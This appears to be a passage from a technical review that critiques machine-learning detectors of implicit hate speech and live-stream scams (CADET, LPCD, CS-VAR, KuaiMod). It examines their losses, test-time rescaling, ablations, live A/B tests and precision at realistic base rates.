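Zhao and colleagues ran a controlled test that comes closer to the question of repackaging. They had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets with insinuation, stereotypes or coded language, while keeping the target and the prejudice. They checked the rewrites by hand and kept 375. The classifiers had all been trained only on explicit hate. CADET scored 0.76, HATE-WATCH 0.68, PEACE 0.63, HateBERT 0.56 and HateXplain 0.55.

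These scores seem to come from hateful posts alone. The researchers also made harmless rewrites, to check that the models weren't flagging every rewritten post, but left them out of the scoring. With no harmless posts, precision is always 1 and a macro-F1 could not exceed 0.5, so the published figures are probably F1 for the hateful class. If *R* is recall, then

F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R*)

An F1 of 0.76 therefore means CADET caught about 61% of the rewrites, or 230 posts, while HATE-WATCH's 0.68 means 52%, or 193 posts. The difference of 37 posts is larger than sampling error would usually produce. But a classifier that flagged everything would score 1.00, and all of these classifiers had trained on splits with mostly hateful posts. CADET may recognise more implicit hate, or it may flag more posts of any kind. Scores on the harmless rewrites would help to distinguish these explanations.

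Zhao and colleagues call CADET's loss of accuracy minimal, but they don't report its scores on the same 375 posts before rewriting, which are needed to measure the loss. If CADET caught 95% of the originals, it lost 34 points. They also don't say whether they kept the originals out of the training data. A model that had seen a post in its explicit form might recognise the rewrite from its topic. Still, this is their only experiment that holds intent and target fixed for each post, and CADET did best on it.

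### Two styles and many packagings

CADET's flip works because style has only two values, so every post has exactly one alternative. A live-stream scam has several possible stories, so a model would have to choose which one to switch to. A longer list of styles would solve that problem for known stories, but it would not include new ones.

The labels "explicit" and "implicit" also describe how openly a writer expresses an aim, not the story around it. A lottery scam and a job-offer scam are both implicit, so CADET's style factor could be the same for each, and flipping it would not turn one into the other. The implicit category is broad even for hate speech. Ocampo and colleagues label implicitness, subtlety and the kind of implicit language separately. If writers switched from sarcasm to stereotypes after a platform started catching the sarcasm, their style would still be implicit.

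The datasets also define "explicit" differently. DynaHate's posts count as explicit if they contain slurs or similar insults, while human annotators decided which of AbuseEval's posts were explicit. The released data include a third definition, under which a post is explicit if its average score on Google's Perspective is at least 0.4. Only 17.8% of the posts in AbuseEval's explicit test set meet it.

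Zhao and colleagues argue that a two-valued style factor lets CADET generalise even when all its training posts have the same style. DynaHate's implicit training split, for example, contains no explicit posts, so flipping the style sets the factor to a value that no real training post had. The decoder therefore has no examples of what an explicit version should look like. The cycle loss does not supply this information, because a model that ignored the style factor could still recover the original post after two flips. Training CADET on checked pairs like the 375 rewrites would show the decoder what a flip should change.

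## Latent counterfactual training for live-stream fraud

In *Outsmarting the Chameleon*, Qiao and colleagues present Latent-Predictive Counterfactual Decoupling (LPCD), which changes a scam's packaging without a list of possible stories. It splits each session's vector into an intent part and a packaging part, replaces a scam's packaging with the average packaging of sessions labelled safe, and trains the classifier to give the same score after the swap. On sessions from four months after training, LPCD scored higher than all nine general-purpose methods, but more than half of its gain in October came from a separate adjustment at test time.

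### Why LPCD does not edit the stream

An editor turning a lottery scam into a job-offer scam by hand would have to change much more than the host's script. An average session in the training data has about 700 actions by 35 users, many of them responses to the story. In the handicraft scam, planted viewers claim to have earned money at home. If the host sold cheap phones instead, they would have to claim that their phones had arrived. Different real viewers might have joined, asked other questions and left at other times. Nobody knows what they would have done, so no edited version is the correct one. Qiao and colleagues call such edits ill-defined, because it is hard to specify a change to one part of a stream that keeps the whole stream coherent.

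LPCD edits the session vector instead. In the main experiments, AC-MIL produces this vector, which has 128 numbers. Qiao and colleagues explain in *Live or Lie* that AC-MIL summarises the session in four ways (by action, by user, by time window, and by one user's actions within one window) and adds up the summaries with learned weights.

Editing this vector avoids having to invent hundreds of viewer reactions, but no one can read the results and reject the bad ones, as Zhao and colleagues could with GPT-4's rewrites of hateful tweets. A reviewer cannot tell from 128 changed numbers whether they still describe a scam, or any stream that could exist.

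### Splitting the session vector

Let *x* be the session vector. A small network turns it into a shared vector *h*, from which two branches produce the intent factor and the packaging factor, each with 32 numbers:

*h* = *f*_shared(*x*), *z*_int = *f*_int(*h*), *z*_pack = *f*_pack(*h*)

At this stage the two branches differ only in name. Two losses then shape the split. The first uses a decoder *D*, which tries to rebuild the session vector from both factors:

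reconstruction loss = ‖*x* − *D*(*z*_int, *z*_pack)‖²

This loss keeps the branches from discarding too much of the session. The second discourages them from carrying the same information:

orthogonality loss = (1/*B*) ‖*Z*_intᵀ *Z*_pack‖²

Here *B* is the number of sessions in a training batch, and each matrix *Z* has one row per session. For each pairing of an intent number with a packaging number, LPCD multiplies the two within each session and adds up the products over the batch. The loss is the sum of the squared totals, divided by *B*.

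For example, suppose each session vector in a batch has only two numbers, one for the strength of instructions to contact someone outside the platform and one for the amount of lottery talk.

| Session | Outside contact | Lottery talk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery scam | 2 | 3 | Harmful |
| Honest shop | 1.5 | 0 | Safe |
| Honest prize draw | 0 | 3 | Safe |
| Singer | 0 | 0 | Safe |

Suppose also that the intent branch has learned to extract the first number and the packaging branch the second. The decoder can then rebuild every session exactly, so the reconstruction loss is 0. But the products are 6, 0, 0 and 0, so the orthogonality loss is 6²/4 = 9.

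The split is right, but the loss is positive because the scam combines a strong instruction with a lot of lottery talk. LPCD assumes that scammers choose a story to suit their aim, so the true factors should be related, yet this loss discourages that relation. Qiao and colleagues reply that the loss is a soft constraint that does not require independence. They also give it a weight of only 0.0005 or 0.001, so it would add less than 0.01 to the total loss in this example.

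### A scam in average packaging

For each harmful session in a batch, LPCD keeps the intent factor and replaces the packaging factor with the mean packaging of the batch's safe sessions, *z̄*_safe. The decoder turns the result into a counterfactual session vector:

*x*_CF = *D*(*z*_int, *z̄*_safe)

The mean lottery talk in the three safe sessions is 1, so the counterfactual of the scam is (2, 1), with the same instruction to viewers and an ordinary amount of lottery talk. A real batch has 128 sessions, about 12 of them harmful.

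Qiao and colleagues chose the mean because it gives training a stable target that does not depend on the details of any one scam. But the average of a shop, a prize draw and a singer may not resemble any real stream. Scammers who abandon lotteries also switch to another story that serves their aim, rather than to an average of stories. Swapping packaging between two scams in the batch would imitate that switch more closely, though some combinations might make no sense.

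LPCD then applies two consistency losses. For the first, the intent branch reads the counterfactual vector and produces a new intent factor, *z*_CF. The loss compares it with the original:

representation loss = max(0, *m* + average sim(*z*_int, *z*_int of safe sessions) − sim(*z*_int, *z*_CF))

The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the margin *m* is 1. If a scam's intent factor has a similarity of 0.9 to its counterfactual and an average of 0.2 to the safe sessions, the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The loss is zero when the first similarity exceeds the second by at least 1. Minimizing it keeps intent stable under the swap and pushes harmful sessions away from safe ones.

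Training does not adjust the decoder or the intent branch's second reading to reduce this loss, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by producing easier counterfactuals. At each step, *z*_CF is therefore a fixed target, and the loss moves the original intent factor towards it.

The second consistency loss concerns the classifier *g*, which receives both factors and returns a logit, the score before its conversion to a probability:

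prediction loss = (*g*(*z*_int, *z*_pack) − *g*(*z*_int, *z̄*_safe))²

Suppose that in the example

*g* = 1.5 × outside contact + lottery talk − 4

The scam's logit is 2 (probability 0.88). With average packaging its logit is 0 (probability 0.50), so the prediction loss is 4. Training can lower this loss by reducing the weight on lottery talk. With that weight at zero, a classifier with *g* = 3 × outside contact − 4 gives the scam a probability of 0.88 in either packaging, so the loss is zero. The honest prize draw's probability falls from 0.27 to 0.02, but the honest shop's rises from 0.15 to 0.62, because the classifier now depends entirely on outside contact.

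Unlike CADET's printed consistency loss, this one can be positive, because the classifier still reads the packaging. The complete objective adds these losses to the ordinary classification loss:

total = classification + λ₁ reconstruction + λ₂ orthogonality + λ₃ representation + λ₄ prediction

Training uses only the classification loss for the first five passes through the data, so the model has already learned which cues go with the labels when the other losses begin.

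### Rescaling the packaging at test time

LPCD makes one more change after training. Qiao and colleagues argue that new tactics can make packaging numbers larger or smaller overall and so disturb the classifier. They measure the typical size of each number by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of its average squared value. If σ_train is the RMS of one packaging number among safe training sessions and σ_test is its RMS among recent sessions, LPCD multiplies that number by

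γ = σ_train / σ_test

Suppose hosts of all kinds start talking about prizes twice as much. The honest prize draw's lottery talk rises from 3 to 6, and the first classifier's score for it rises from 0.27 to 0.88. If σ_test is also twice σ_train, γ is 0.5, and rescaling returns the lottery talk to 3 and the score to 0.27. The adjustment requires no labels or retraining.

On a live platform, σ_test would be a running estimate in which each new batch counts for 10%. In the offline experiments, the researchers calculated it from the current test batch alone, so a session's score depended on which other sessions shared its batch.

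### Scores four months later

The table compares AC-MIL alone with AC-MIL plus LPCD on the same test sets as before.

| Test | Model | PR-AUC | F1 | Recall at a 10% false positive rate | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May ID | AC-MIL | 0.7676 | 0.7002 | 0.8722 | 12.6% |
| | With LPCD | 0.7841 | 0.7121 | 0.8832 | 11.6% |
| September OOD | AC-MIL | 0.7045 | 0.6428 | 0.8118 | 17.1% |
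| | With LPCD | 0.7300 | 0.6828 | 0.8529 | 15.9% |
| June ID | AC-MIL | 0.7311 | 0.6777 | 0.8546 | 13.5% |
| | With LPCD | 0.7454 | 0.6877 | 0.8768 | 12.9% |
| October OOD | AC-MIL | 0.6858 | 0.6235 | 0.7957 | 21.3% |
| | With LPCD | 0.7287 | 0.6779 | 0.8600 | 17.3% |

LPCD improves every measure on every test, with larger gains on the later sessions. In October, catching 90 harmful sessions would produce about 173 false alarms instead of 213. Qiao and colleagues mark all of LPCD's results as statistically significant but don't name the statistical test or give the number of training runs.

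LPCD slows the decline in performance over time more on the June dataset than on the May dataset. Between the June and October tests, PR-AUC falls by 0.017 with LPCD and by 0.045 with AC-MIL alone. Between the May and September tests, it falls by 0.054 with LPCD and by 0.063 with AC-MIL alone. On the May dataset, LPCD mostly improves performance at both dates rather than slowing the decline.

The researchers also added LPCD to four weaker backbones and tested them on the October sessions:

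| Backbone | PR-AUC alone | PR-AUC with LPCD | False positive rate at 90% recall, alone | With LPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.6208 | 0.6573 | 25.5% | 22.3% |
| Reformer | 0.6189 | 0.6683 | 26.4% | 23.0% |
| TimeMIL | 0.6316 | 0.6779 | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| TAIL-MIL | 0.6365 | 0.6826 | 23.9% | 19.6% |

The other four backbones show PR-AUC gains of 0.037 to 0.049, about as large as the gain on AC-MIL, so LPCD is unlikely to work only because of some peculiarity of AC-MIL. However, all five experiments share one test set, so an unusual feature of those two days in October could have helped every backbone. Even with LPCD, none of the four reaches the 0.6858 that AC-MIL scores without it, so the choice of backbone matters at least as much as LPCD.

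### Where the October gain comes from

For October, Qiao and colleagues also report LPCD without rescaling, so we can divide its gain over AC-MIL into the part from causal training and the part from rescaling. "Causal training" here means everything LPCD adds before test time, including the extra layers and all four losses.

| Measure | AC-MIL | Causal training | Causal training and rescaling | Share of the gain from rescaling |
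|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.6858 | 0.7053 | 0.7287 | 55% |
| F1 | 0.6235 | 0.6388 | 0.6779 | 72% |
| Recall at a 10% false positive rate | 0.7957 | 0.8178 | 0.8600 | 66% |
| False positive rate at 90% recall | 21.3% | 20.4% | 17.3% | 78% |

Causal training raises PR-AUC by 0.0195, and rescaling adds another 0.0234. On the measures that best reflect a reviewer's workload, rescaling accounts for at least two-thirds of the combined gain.

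This changes the comparison with the general-purpose methods, for which the paper does not report any test-time adjustment. With rescaling, LPCD's October PR-AUC is 0.035 higher than that of CORAL, the best of these methods. Without rescaling, the lead is 0.011, about the standard error of a single score. At 90% recall, Mixup has 20.0% false positives, slightly fewer than the 20.4% for LPCD without rescaling. Most of LPCD's lead therefore depends on rescaling, although the researchers take the lead as a sign that LPCD captures causal structure that the other methods miss.

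Rescaling does not need a causal model. LPCD's version adapts an existing technique, adaptive batch normalisation, which adjusts a network's internal statistics to new data. Engineers could apply the same rescaling to AC-MIL's whole session vector or to the features of the model trained with CORAL. Comparing the methods with rescaling applied to all of them would show how much the split into intent and packaging adds. The researchers give no breakdown for September or for the other four backbones.

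### What rescaling corrects

Rescaling depends mainly on honest streams, which make up ten-elevenths of each test set, although Qiao and colleagues present it as a defence against scammers' new tactics. Suppose a packaging number has an RMS of 1 in both classes. If only scammers doubled theirs, the RMS of a typical batch would rise to 1.13, compared with 1.93 if only honest hosts did. Ordinary streams, or the sample of them, did change between June and autumn, as the larger audiences show. Some of the gain from rescaling may therefore come from correcting ordinary drift.

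The share of harmful sessions in a batch also affects the factor, because the training figure comes from safe sessions alone while the test figure covers all sessions. Suppose the RMS is 1 for safe sessions and 3 for harmful ones, and neither has changed since training. With one harmful session for every ten harmless ones, γ is 0.76, so LPCD still shrinks the packaging by about a quarter. If only 1% of sessions were harmful, γ would be 0.96. Qiao and colleagues warn on their public dataset's page that the 1:10 sampling affects metrics and thresholds, and in LPCD's offline tests it also affects the model's input.

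The number of harmful sessions per batch would also vary by chance, usually between 5 and 18 if test batches held 128 sessions, as training batches did. The paper does not describe the order of the test sessions. If a test file listed all the harmful sessions together, the factor would differ between harmful and harmless batches and would carry information about the label that no live platform has. Shuffling the sessions several times, and repeating the test with fewer harmful ones, would show whether the results depend on the order of the sessions or the number of harmful ones.

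The researchers tried four other adjustments on the same trained model:

| Adjustment to the packaging or score | PR-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7053 | 0.6388 |
| Give every packaging vector the same length | 0.7061 | 0.6008 |
| Use the lower of the actual and counterfactual scores | 0.7055 | 0.6388 |
| Move the mean back to its training value | 0.7053 | 0.6362 |
| Match the mean, spread and correlations to training | 0.7051 | 0.6361 |
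| Rescale each number (the standard method) | 0.7287 | 0.6779 |

They conclude that the main obstacle after training is a change in the size of packaging numbers. The fifth row is hard to reconcile with this, because adjusting both the mean and the spread gains nothing. The square of a number's RMS equals its squared mean plus its variance, so restoring the mean and the spread also restores the RMS, provided that the adjustment uses the same reference sessions. They explain the row by saying that the orthogonality loss had already removed correlations between packaging numbers, but that loss compares packaging with intent, not packaging numbers with one another. The full adjustment may have failed because it requires estimates of 528 variances and covariances, which are noisy in a small batch. Or the benefit of simple rescaling may come from using safe sessions as the reference.

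The counterfactual check in the third row is the most direct use of LPCD's causal idea at test time. It scores each session twice, once as it is and once in average safe packaging, and keeps the lower score. The check leaves recall at a 10% false positive rate and the false positive rate at 90% recall unchanged to four decimal places. The classifier still responds to packaging, since rescaling the packaging raises PR-AUC by 0.0234, so these unchanged figures do not show that training made it insensitive to packaging.

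One possible explanation for both results is that the classifier still uses packaging as evidence that a session is safe, which it can do because the prediction loss applies only to harmful sessions. Replacing an honest stream's packaging with the average would then raise its score, and the check, which keeps the lower score, would keep the original. Rescaling would strengthen or weaken this evidence and so change the ranking. Nobody has tested this explanation, but LPCD's final score depends on packaging whether or not it is correct.

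### Removing one part at a time

Qiao and colleagues retrained LPCD without some of its losses and tested each version on the October sessions:

| Version | PR-AUC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| AC-MIL alone | 0.6858 | 21.3% |
| No reconstruction loss | 0.6812 | 21.9% |
| No orthogonality loss | 0.6853 | 21.8% |
| Neither of these two separation losses | 0.6881 | 21.2% |
| Neither consistency loss | 0.6889 | 22.7% |
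| No prediction loss | 0.6929 | 21.3% |
| No representation loss | 0.6945 | 21.8% |
| All losses, no rescaling | 0.7053 | 20.4% |
| Full LPCD | 0.7287 | 17.3% |

The model scores slightly below plain AC-MIL when only one separation loss is removed, and slightly above it when both are. The researchers suggest that partial separation misleads the model, and that without any separation it relies on a stable but non-causal representation. But the differences from AC-MIL are at most 0.005, and repeated training runs might reverse them.

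The reconstruction loss may matter simply because it is the only loss that trains the decoder. Gradient blocking stops the representation loss from training the decoder, and the prediction loss does not use it. Without the reconstruction loss, the decoder keeps its random starting values and produces meaningless counterfactual vectors. This applies to two versions in the table, the one without reconstruction and the one without either separation loss. Their low scores show that LPCD needs a working decoder, but they are weak evidence that it needs intent and packaging to be separate.

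Removing one consistency loss seems to lower the score a lot, by 0.034 or 0.036 compared with the full model. The interpretation depends on whether the reduced versions were also rescaled. They probably were, since the published comparison treats rescaling as one more part to remove. In that case, rescaling helps only a model trained with all the losses, because a version that lacks one of them scores below 0.7053 even after rescaling. The 55% is then the share that rescaling contributes when it is added last, and it might contribute much less to another model. If the reduced versions were not rescaled, they should be compared with 0.7053, and each consistency loss adds only about 0.01.

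In tests on the May dataset, small weights on the prediction loss gave the best results on later sessions, and a weight of 1.0 made them worse. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty constrains the decision boundary too much. This fits the theory of invariance, in which a classifier that has to ignore the story also loses the evidence in it. It fits less well with the idea that packaging contributes only spurious cues.

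Two details make the tuning results harder to trust. With a weight of 0.05, the paper reports a September PR-AUC of 0.7460, well above the 0.7300 in its main results, and does not explain the difference. The 0.7300 is also the highest September score among the weights tried for the representation loss. The researchers chose both weights by grid search, trying every combination from a short list, but do not say which sessions they used to compare the combinations. If they used the September test, its score is too optimistic, the same problem Kamath and colleagues found in the first test of invariant risk minimisation.

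### Whether the intent factor contains intent

None of these scores shows that LPCD found the scammers' aims, because the data contain no labels for aims. In the public version of the dataset, Qiao and colleagues give each session a single label from 0 to 3 and treat everything above 0 as harmful, but they do not explain what the three higher values mean.

Qiao and colleagues recognise that an intent factor trained only on labels may pick up cues from the packaging, and they designed the consistency losses to remove these cues. But the losses do not determine which branch holds which factor. Suppose the branches in the four-session example swap roles, so the "intent" branch encodes lottery talk and the "packaging" branch encodes outside contact. The mean outside contact among safe sessions is 0.5, so the counterfactual of the scam becomes (0.5, 3). This is close to the honest prize draw,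 yet the model learns to treat it as the same scam.

The consistency losses do not reveal the mistake. The decoder still rebuilds every session, and the orthogonality loss is still 9. The intent branch reads the same amount of lottery talk before and after the swap, and a classifier that uses only this branch has a prediction loss of zero. The choice between the two arrangements then depends on which cue better separates harmful sessions from safe ones. In the toy lottery case, lottery talk was right 85% of the time and outside contact 75%, so training would favor the wrong arrangement. The intent branch has 32 numbers, so it could also hold both cues.

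Real data may pose less of a problem. The May training set has about 16,000 harmful sessions, and if they cover many stories, a sign of redirection that recurs in all of them may predict harm better than any one story. Ordinary training would also favour such a sign, so the benefit of LPCD's causal losses has to be measured against ordinary training. The October gain in that comparison is 0.0195 before rescaling.

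The researchers give the classifier both the intent and packaging factors so that it has the full context of the session. This leaves it unclear whether the intent factor alone is enough to detect scams in new packaging. A simple test would be to give a classifier only that factor, but they report no such result.

### Similar plots without a causal split

The paper's direct evidence that packaging and intent are separated is a pair of t-SNE plots, which show long vectors as points on a flat map and keep similar vectors close together as far as possible. Qiao and colleagues plotted sessions from two kinds of scam, one offering handicraft jobs and one offering luxury goods at absurdly low prices. The two kinds form separate groups in the plot of packaging factors but a single group in the plot of intent factors, which the researchers attribute to the scams' shared aim of moving viewers off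 the platform.

The harm label alone could explain why the two groups form a single cluster. The representation loss pushes the intent factors of all harmful sessions away from those of safe ones, regardless of the scammers' aims. Both groups in the plot are harmful, so they would probably end up close together even if the factor held no information about aims. Adding a third harmful group with a different aim, such as fraudulent sales completed on the platform, would make the test informative. If this group joined the same cluster, the factor would be measuring harm in general, whereas the case for intent would be much stronger if it stayed apart.

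A related method produces a similar picture without a split. *Deja Vu in Plots* (Qiao, Ao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CS-VAR, which looks for routines that recur in different sessions. Its examples include a part-time job scam and a cheap phone scam that follow nearly the same steps, from the first promotion to hurrying the audience at the end. In training, a small model selects up to eight suspicious segments from a session and, for each one, finds the most similar segment in another session. A language model then rates the evidence, and the small model learns to reproduce its ratings.

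CS-VAR has no packaging factor and no counterfactuals, yet its t-SNE plot shows sessions with fake prize draws, cheap jewellery and part-time jobs in one cluster, and blind-box betting and sports betting in another. Grouping scams with different cover stories is therefore weak evidence of causal separation, since a model can do it by recognising similar routines. Unlike LPCD's plot, CS-VAR's also shows two harmful schemes that stay apart.

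The same study describes a host who offers kittens for low-cost adoption. One viewer keeps sending small gifts, another claims to have adopted a kitten, and the host tells the audience to contact an assistant. CS-VAR flagged the staged persuasion although the story differs from the usual job and phone scams. On the in-distribution tests, CS-VAR's PR-AUC was 0.7721 for May and 0.7322 for June, compared with 0.7841 and 0.7454 for LPCD. Qiao and colleagues did not test CS-VAR on the September and October sessions, so it is unknown whether recognising routines would hold up as well as LPCD after four months.

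### Missed scams among the safe sessions

LPCD relies more on the safe label than ordinary training does, because safe sessions also supply the average packaging and the intent factors that scams have to move away from. Some sessions labeled safe are probably scams that nobody reported.

The effect on the average should be small. If 4% of the "safe" sessions are missed scams with a packaging value of 3 and the rest average 1, the mean rises to 1.08. The representation loss is more of a concern. If Douyin catches lottery scams but misses the first job-offer scams, training pushes their intent factors apart when they should match. Each missed scam has little weight in the average over a batch, but the error always points in the same direction. The paper does not discuss missed harm. Removing the safe sessions that most resemble known scams before calculating these averages could limit the damage,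 but it would also remove honest streams that look suspicious, which are the most useful for training.

Other researchers can check only part of this, because the LPCD code is public but the released data contain only the sessions from May and June. *Consolidate metadata and add paper/project links*, an update to the dataset's page that nielsr of Hugging Face proposed, identifies the data as the official LPCD dataset but lists no files from September or October. Qiao and colleagues also masked personal details in the released sessions, which made them harder to classify. AC-MIL's PR-AUC fell to 0.6518 on the May test and 0.6120 on the June test. Other researchers could still train LPCD on the masked data, label the story and the aim of a few hundred scams from the text, and measure how well each factor predicts each label.

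## Evidence from live platforms

The offline tests of LPCD used recorded sessions, so they could not measure how scammers react to its decisions or how those decisions affect viewers. Live tests can measure both if they run long enough and record what happens to users. Qiao and colleagues report one live test of LPCD, which covers two days and gives only classification scores. TikTok and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, have measured effects on users, but neither of the systems they tested uses a causal method.

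### Two days in January

Qiao and colleagues tested LPCD on live-streaming traffic from 18 and 19 January 2026 and compared it with two models already in use. The first, an XGBoost model, combines many small decision trees to make a preliminary judgement from statistics about the host's past activity and indicators from the current session. The second, a Transformer, reads all of a session's actions as one long sequence.

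| Model | PR-AUC | F1 | Recall at a 10% false positive rate | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.4229 | 0.4281 | 0.5637 | 57.79% |
| Transformer | 0.5855 | 0.6107 | 0.7525 | 22.87% |
| LPCD | 0.6578 | 0.6690 | 0.8410 | 16.25% |

LPCD performs best on every measure. At 90% recall, it flags 29% fewer harmless sessions than the Transformer. The XGBoost model uses the host's history, which a scammer cannot change by rewriting a script, but it performs worst by a wide margin, so features that resist rewriting are not necessarily enough to identify a scam.

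The live test does not show how much of LPCD's lead comes from its causal training, because it omits plain AC-MIL, the backbone LPCD uses in the main offline experiments. In the October test, replacing the Transformer with AC-MIL accounted for 60% of the PR-AUC difference between the Transformer and LPCD, and for half the difference in false positives at 90% recall. The live test also omits general-purpose methods such as IRM and CORAL, and a version of LPCD without rescaling.

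AC-MIL and CS-VAR, the method that looks for recurring scam routines, each had a two-day live test of their own against the same two kinds of model:

| Dates | New model | PR-AUC, new model | PR-AUC, Transformer | False positives at 90% recall, new model | False positives at 90% recall, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 July 2025 | AC-MIL | 0.7355 | 0.6381 | 16.55% | 19.09% |
| 18–19 December 2025 | CS-VAR | 0.6643 | 0.6096 | 19.05% | 21.73% |
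| 18–19 January 2026 | LPCD | 0.6578 | 0.5855 | 16.25% | 22.87% |

Qiao and colleagues found that AC-MIL, which has no causal losses, beat the Transformer by 0.097 in PR-AUC in July. LPCD's lead in January was smaller, at 0.072, but it had the larger lead on false positives, 6.6 percentage points against AC-MIL's 2.5. The comparison is only suggestive because the tests took place six months apart, on different scams, and the researchers do not give the training dates of the live models. Running AC-MIL on the January sessions would have been much more informative.

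The Transformer's scores are further evidence that performance declines in production. Its PR-AUC fell by 8% from July to January. All three tests used ten harmless sessions for each harmful one, so a change in that ratio cannot explain the drop. Outdated training may explain it if the platform left the model unchanged, but if engineers retrained the model between tests, the later sessions were probably harder to classify.

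Qiao and colleagues describe the January test as an A/B test, in which a platform randomly assigns users to two systems and compares what happens to them. But they report only classification scores, which engineers could obtain by running all three models on the same logs without acting on the output. They do not report user complaints, financial losses, removals or successful appeals. Their claim that LPCD improves the platform's safety is therefore an inference from the classification scores.

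A test on live traffic can also favour a new model. By January, scammers had enough time to learn what the older models missed, but they could not have adapted to LPCD if it had not yet acted on any sessions. LPCD could lose some of its lead once scammers notice which streams it stops. The test covered only two days, a Sunday and a Monday, which is too short to show whether that happens.

Selective labels may bias the comparison the other way, because a scam that only LPCD flags may count as a false alarm. Qiao and colleagues do not explain how the sessions in the live logs were labeled.

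### One scam in a thousand sessions

Real traffic probably contains far more than ten harmless sessions for each harmful one. If the harmless sessions in the sample are typical, the recall and false positive rate also apply to full traffic, but the precision does not. With *n* harmless sessions for each harmful one,

precision = recall / (recall + *n* × false positive rate)

The table applies this formula to the January results at 90% recall.

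| Harmless sessions per harmful one | Precision, LPCD | Precision, Transformer | Precision, XGBoost | False alarms per scam caught, LPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 28% | 13% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.55% | 0.39% | 0.16% | 181 |

If there were one harmful session per thousand harmless ones, reviewers using LPCD would open about 181 honest streams for every scam they found. A platform with a million sessions a day would get more than 160,000 daily false alarms. LPCD would still produce 29% fewer false alarms than the Transformer, because the ratio of their false positive rates does not depend on how rare harm is.

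A platform would probably choose a higher threshold and miss more scams. Suppose it wanted nine out of ten flags to be correct and was willing to catch only half the scams. With one scam per thousand harmless sessions, it could allow one false alarm for every 18,000 harmless sessions. The published results give recall only at a false positive rate of 10%, which is 1,800 times as high. The model with the best recall at that rate could have worse recall than others at a threshold strict enough for automatic removal.

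Another option is to narrow the pool before the main classifier runs, perhaps using the XGBoost model's preliminary output. With its threshold set at a 10% false positive rate, the XGBoost model would pass on 56% of scams, raising the ratio from one scam per thousand harmless sessions to one per 177. If LPCD then caught 90% of the remaining scams with the same false positive rate as before, its precision would be about 3%, but the two models together would catch only 51% of all scams. LPCD would probably also make more errors on this pool, because the XGBoost model would already have flagged the harmless sessions in it.

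### A fixed model against a retrained one

Qiao and colleagues compared a method designed to last with the usual alternative, retraining, on the sessions from 16 and 17 October. They retrained AC-MIL on data from 8–14 October, which took 21.8 hours, and did not update LPCD after training it in June.

| Model | Training data | PR-AUC | F1 | Recall at a 10% false positive rate | False positive rate at 90% recall |
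|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-MIL | June | 0.6858 | 0.6235 | 0.7957 | 21.3% |
| AC-MIL, retrained | October | 0.7303 | 0.6603 | 0.8231 | 20.2% |
| LPCD without rescaling | June | 0.7053 | 0.6388 | 0.8178 | 20.4% |
| LPCD | June | 0.7287 | 0.6779 | 0.8600 | 17.3% |

The retrained AC-MIL and the four-month-old LPCD have nearly the same PR-AUC, and LPCD is better on the other three measures. This is the strongest evidence for LPCD, but it depends on rescaling at test time. Without that step, LPCD is worse than the retrained model on all four measures, and causal training recovers only 44% of the PR-AUC that retraining recovers.

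LPCD's lead at 90% recall is also hard to explain. If rescaling only corrected for changes since June, it should not put an old model well ahead of one trained that same week. LPCD has some advantage even when both models are new, but the lead was only 0.5 percentage points on the June in-distribution test, compared with 2.8 in October. Part of the difference could come from the offline rescaling, which depends on the harmful sessions in each test batch. The January test might have settled this if LPCD processed all the traffic, but Qiao and colleagues do not say whether it processed all of it or only the sampled logs.

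The published results do not include a retrained LPCD. It would probably beat a retrained AC-MIL, as the new LPCD did in June, and a platform could use both approaches. It would be more useful to know how often each model needs retraining to stay above a given level of performance. That would require scores from several times after training, such as one, two and three months, but the published results cover only about one week and four months.

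Computing time is a weak argument against weekly retraining, because a 21.8-hour run would occupy the hardware for only 13% of the week. Delays in labeling are a larger obstacle. The retrained model learned from sessions that ended two days before the test, and manual review can take longer than that. A fairer comparison would retrain AC-MIL only on sessions whose labels would have been ready in time.

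Qiao and colleagues also report that LPCD is faster than AC-MIL, processing the October test in 654 seconds instead of 714. They attribute this 8% saving to LPCD's smaller final layers. But LPCD runs AC-MIL first and then does extra work, and the final layers are a tiny part of the whole model. A difference in test conditions seems a more likely cause.

### Daily corrections at Kuaishou

Kuaishou uses viewers' complaints to get new labels quickly. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KuaiMod, a moderation model that the platform updates every day. KuaiMod is a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. It examines a video's frames, title and transcribed speech, and uses viewers' comments if those are not enough to reach a decision. The researchers compare the approach to common law, in which judges follow earlier cases, because new examples change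 the model's decisions without anyone writing a new rule.

Each day, Kuaishou collects videos that drew many reports, dislikes or negative comments, along with popular videos and videos that reviewers consider high-quality. It provisionally labels the first group as violations and the rest as harmless, then looks for videos that KuaiMod classifies differently. Human reviewers decide those cases, and KuaiMod then trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers for a few hundred videos. If viewers objected to a video that the rules allow, it becomes an example of permitted content.

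This process partly solves the problem of selective labels, because viewers can draw attention to violations the model missed. Feedback on a new kind of offensive video could therefore reach KuaiMod within days. Feedback on off-platform scams would be slower, because victims may report them late or never.

In the live test, KuaiMod judged only videos with more than five reports, and Kuaishou stopped promoting those it found in violation. The rate at which users reported videos fell by 24.3% on NEBULA, a lightweight version of the service, and by 19.0% on Featured, which shows higher-quality videos. Each has more than 10 million daily users. Daily users and total viewing time each changed by less than 0.02%.

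These are effects on real users, which the LPCD test does not measure, but a lower report rate does not necessarily mean less harm. Removing a harmless video that many people dislike also lowers the rate. A rule that stopped promoting every video with more than five reports would probably reduce reports even further, without a model. Lu and colleagues do not report how many removals were mistakes, how long the test ran, or how uncertain its results are.

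The report requirement helps when harm is rare. On the researchers' benchmark of 1,000 videos, KuaiMod caught 84.6% of violations and flagged 1.9% of harmless videos. With one violation per thousand harmless videos, its precision would be 4%. If three in ten heavily reported videos were violations, the same error rates would give a precision of 95%. Real precision would be lower because the benchmark's harmless videos are unusually easy to classify. They come from a high-quality selection with no reports and almost no dislikes, and annotators had to agree on every video.

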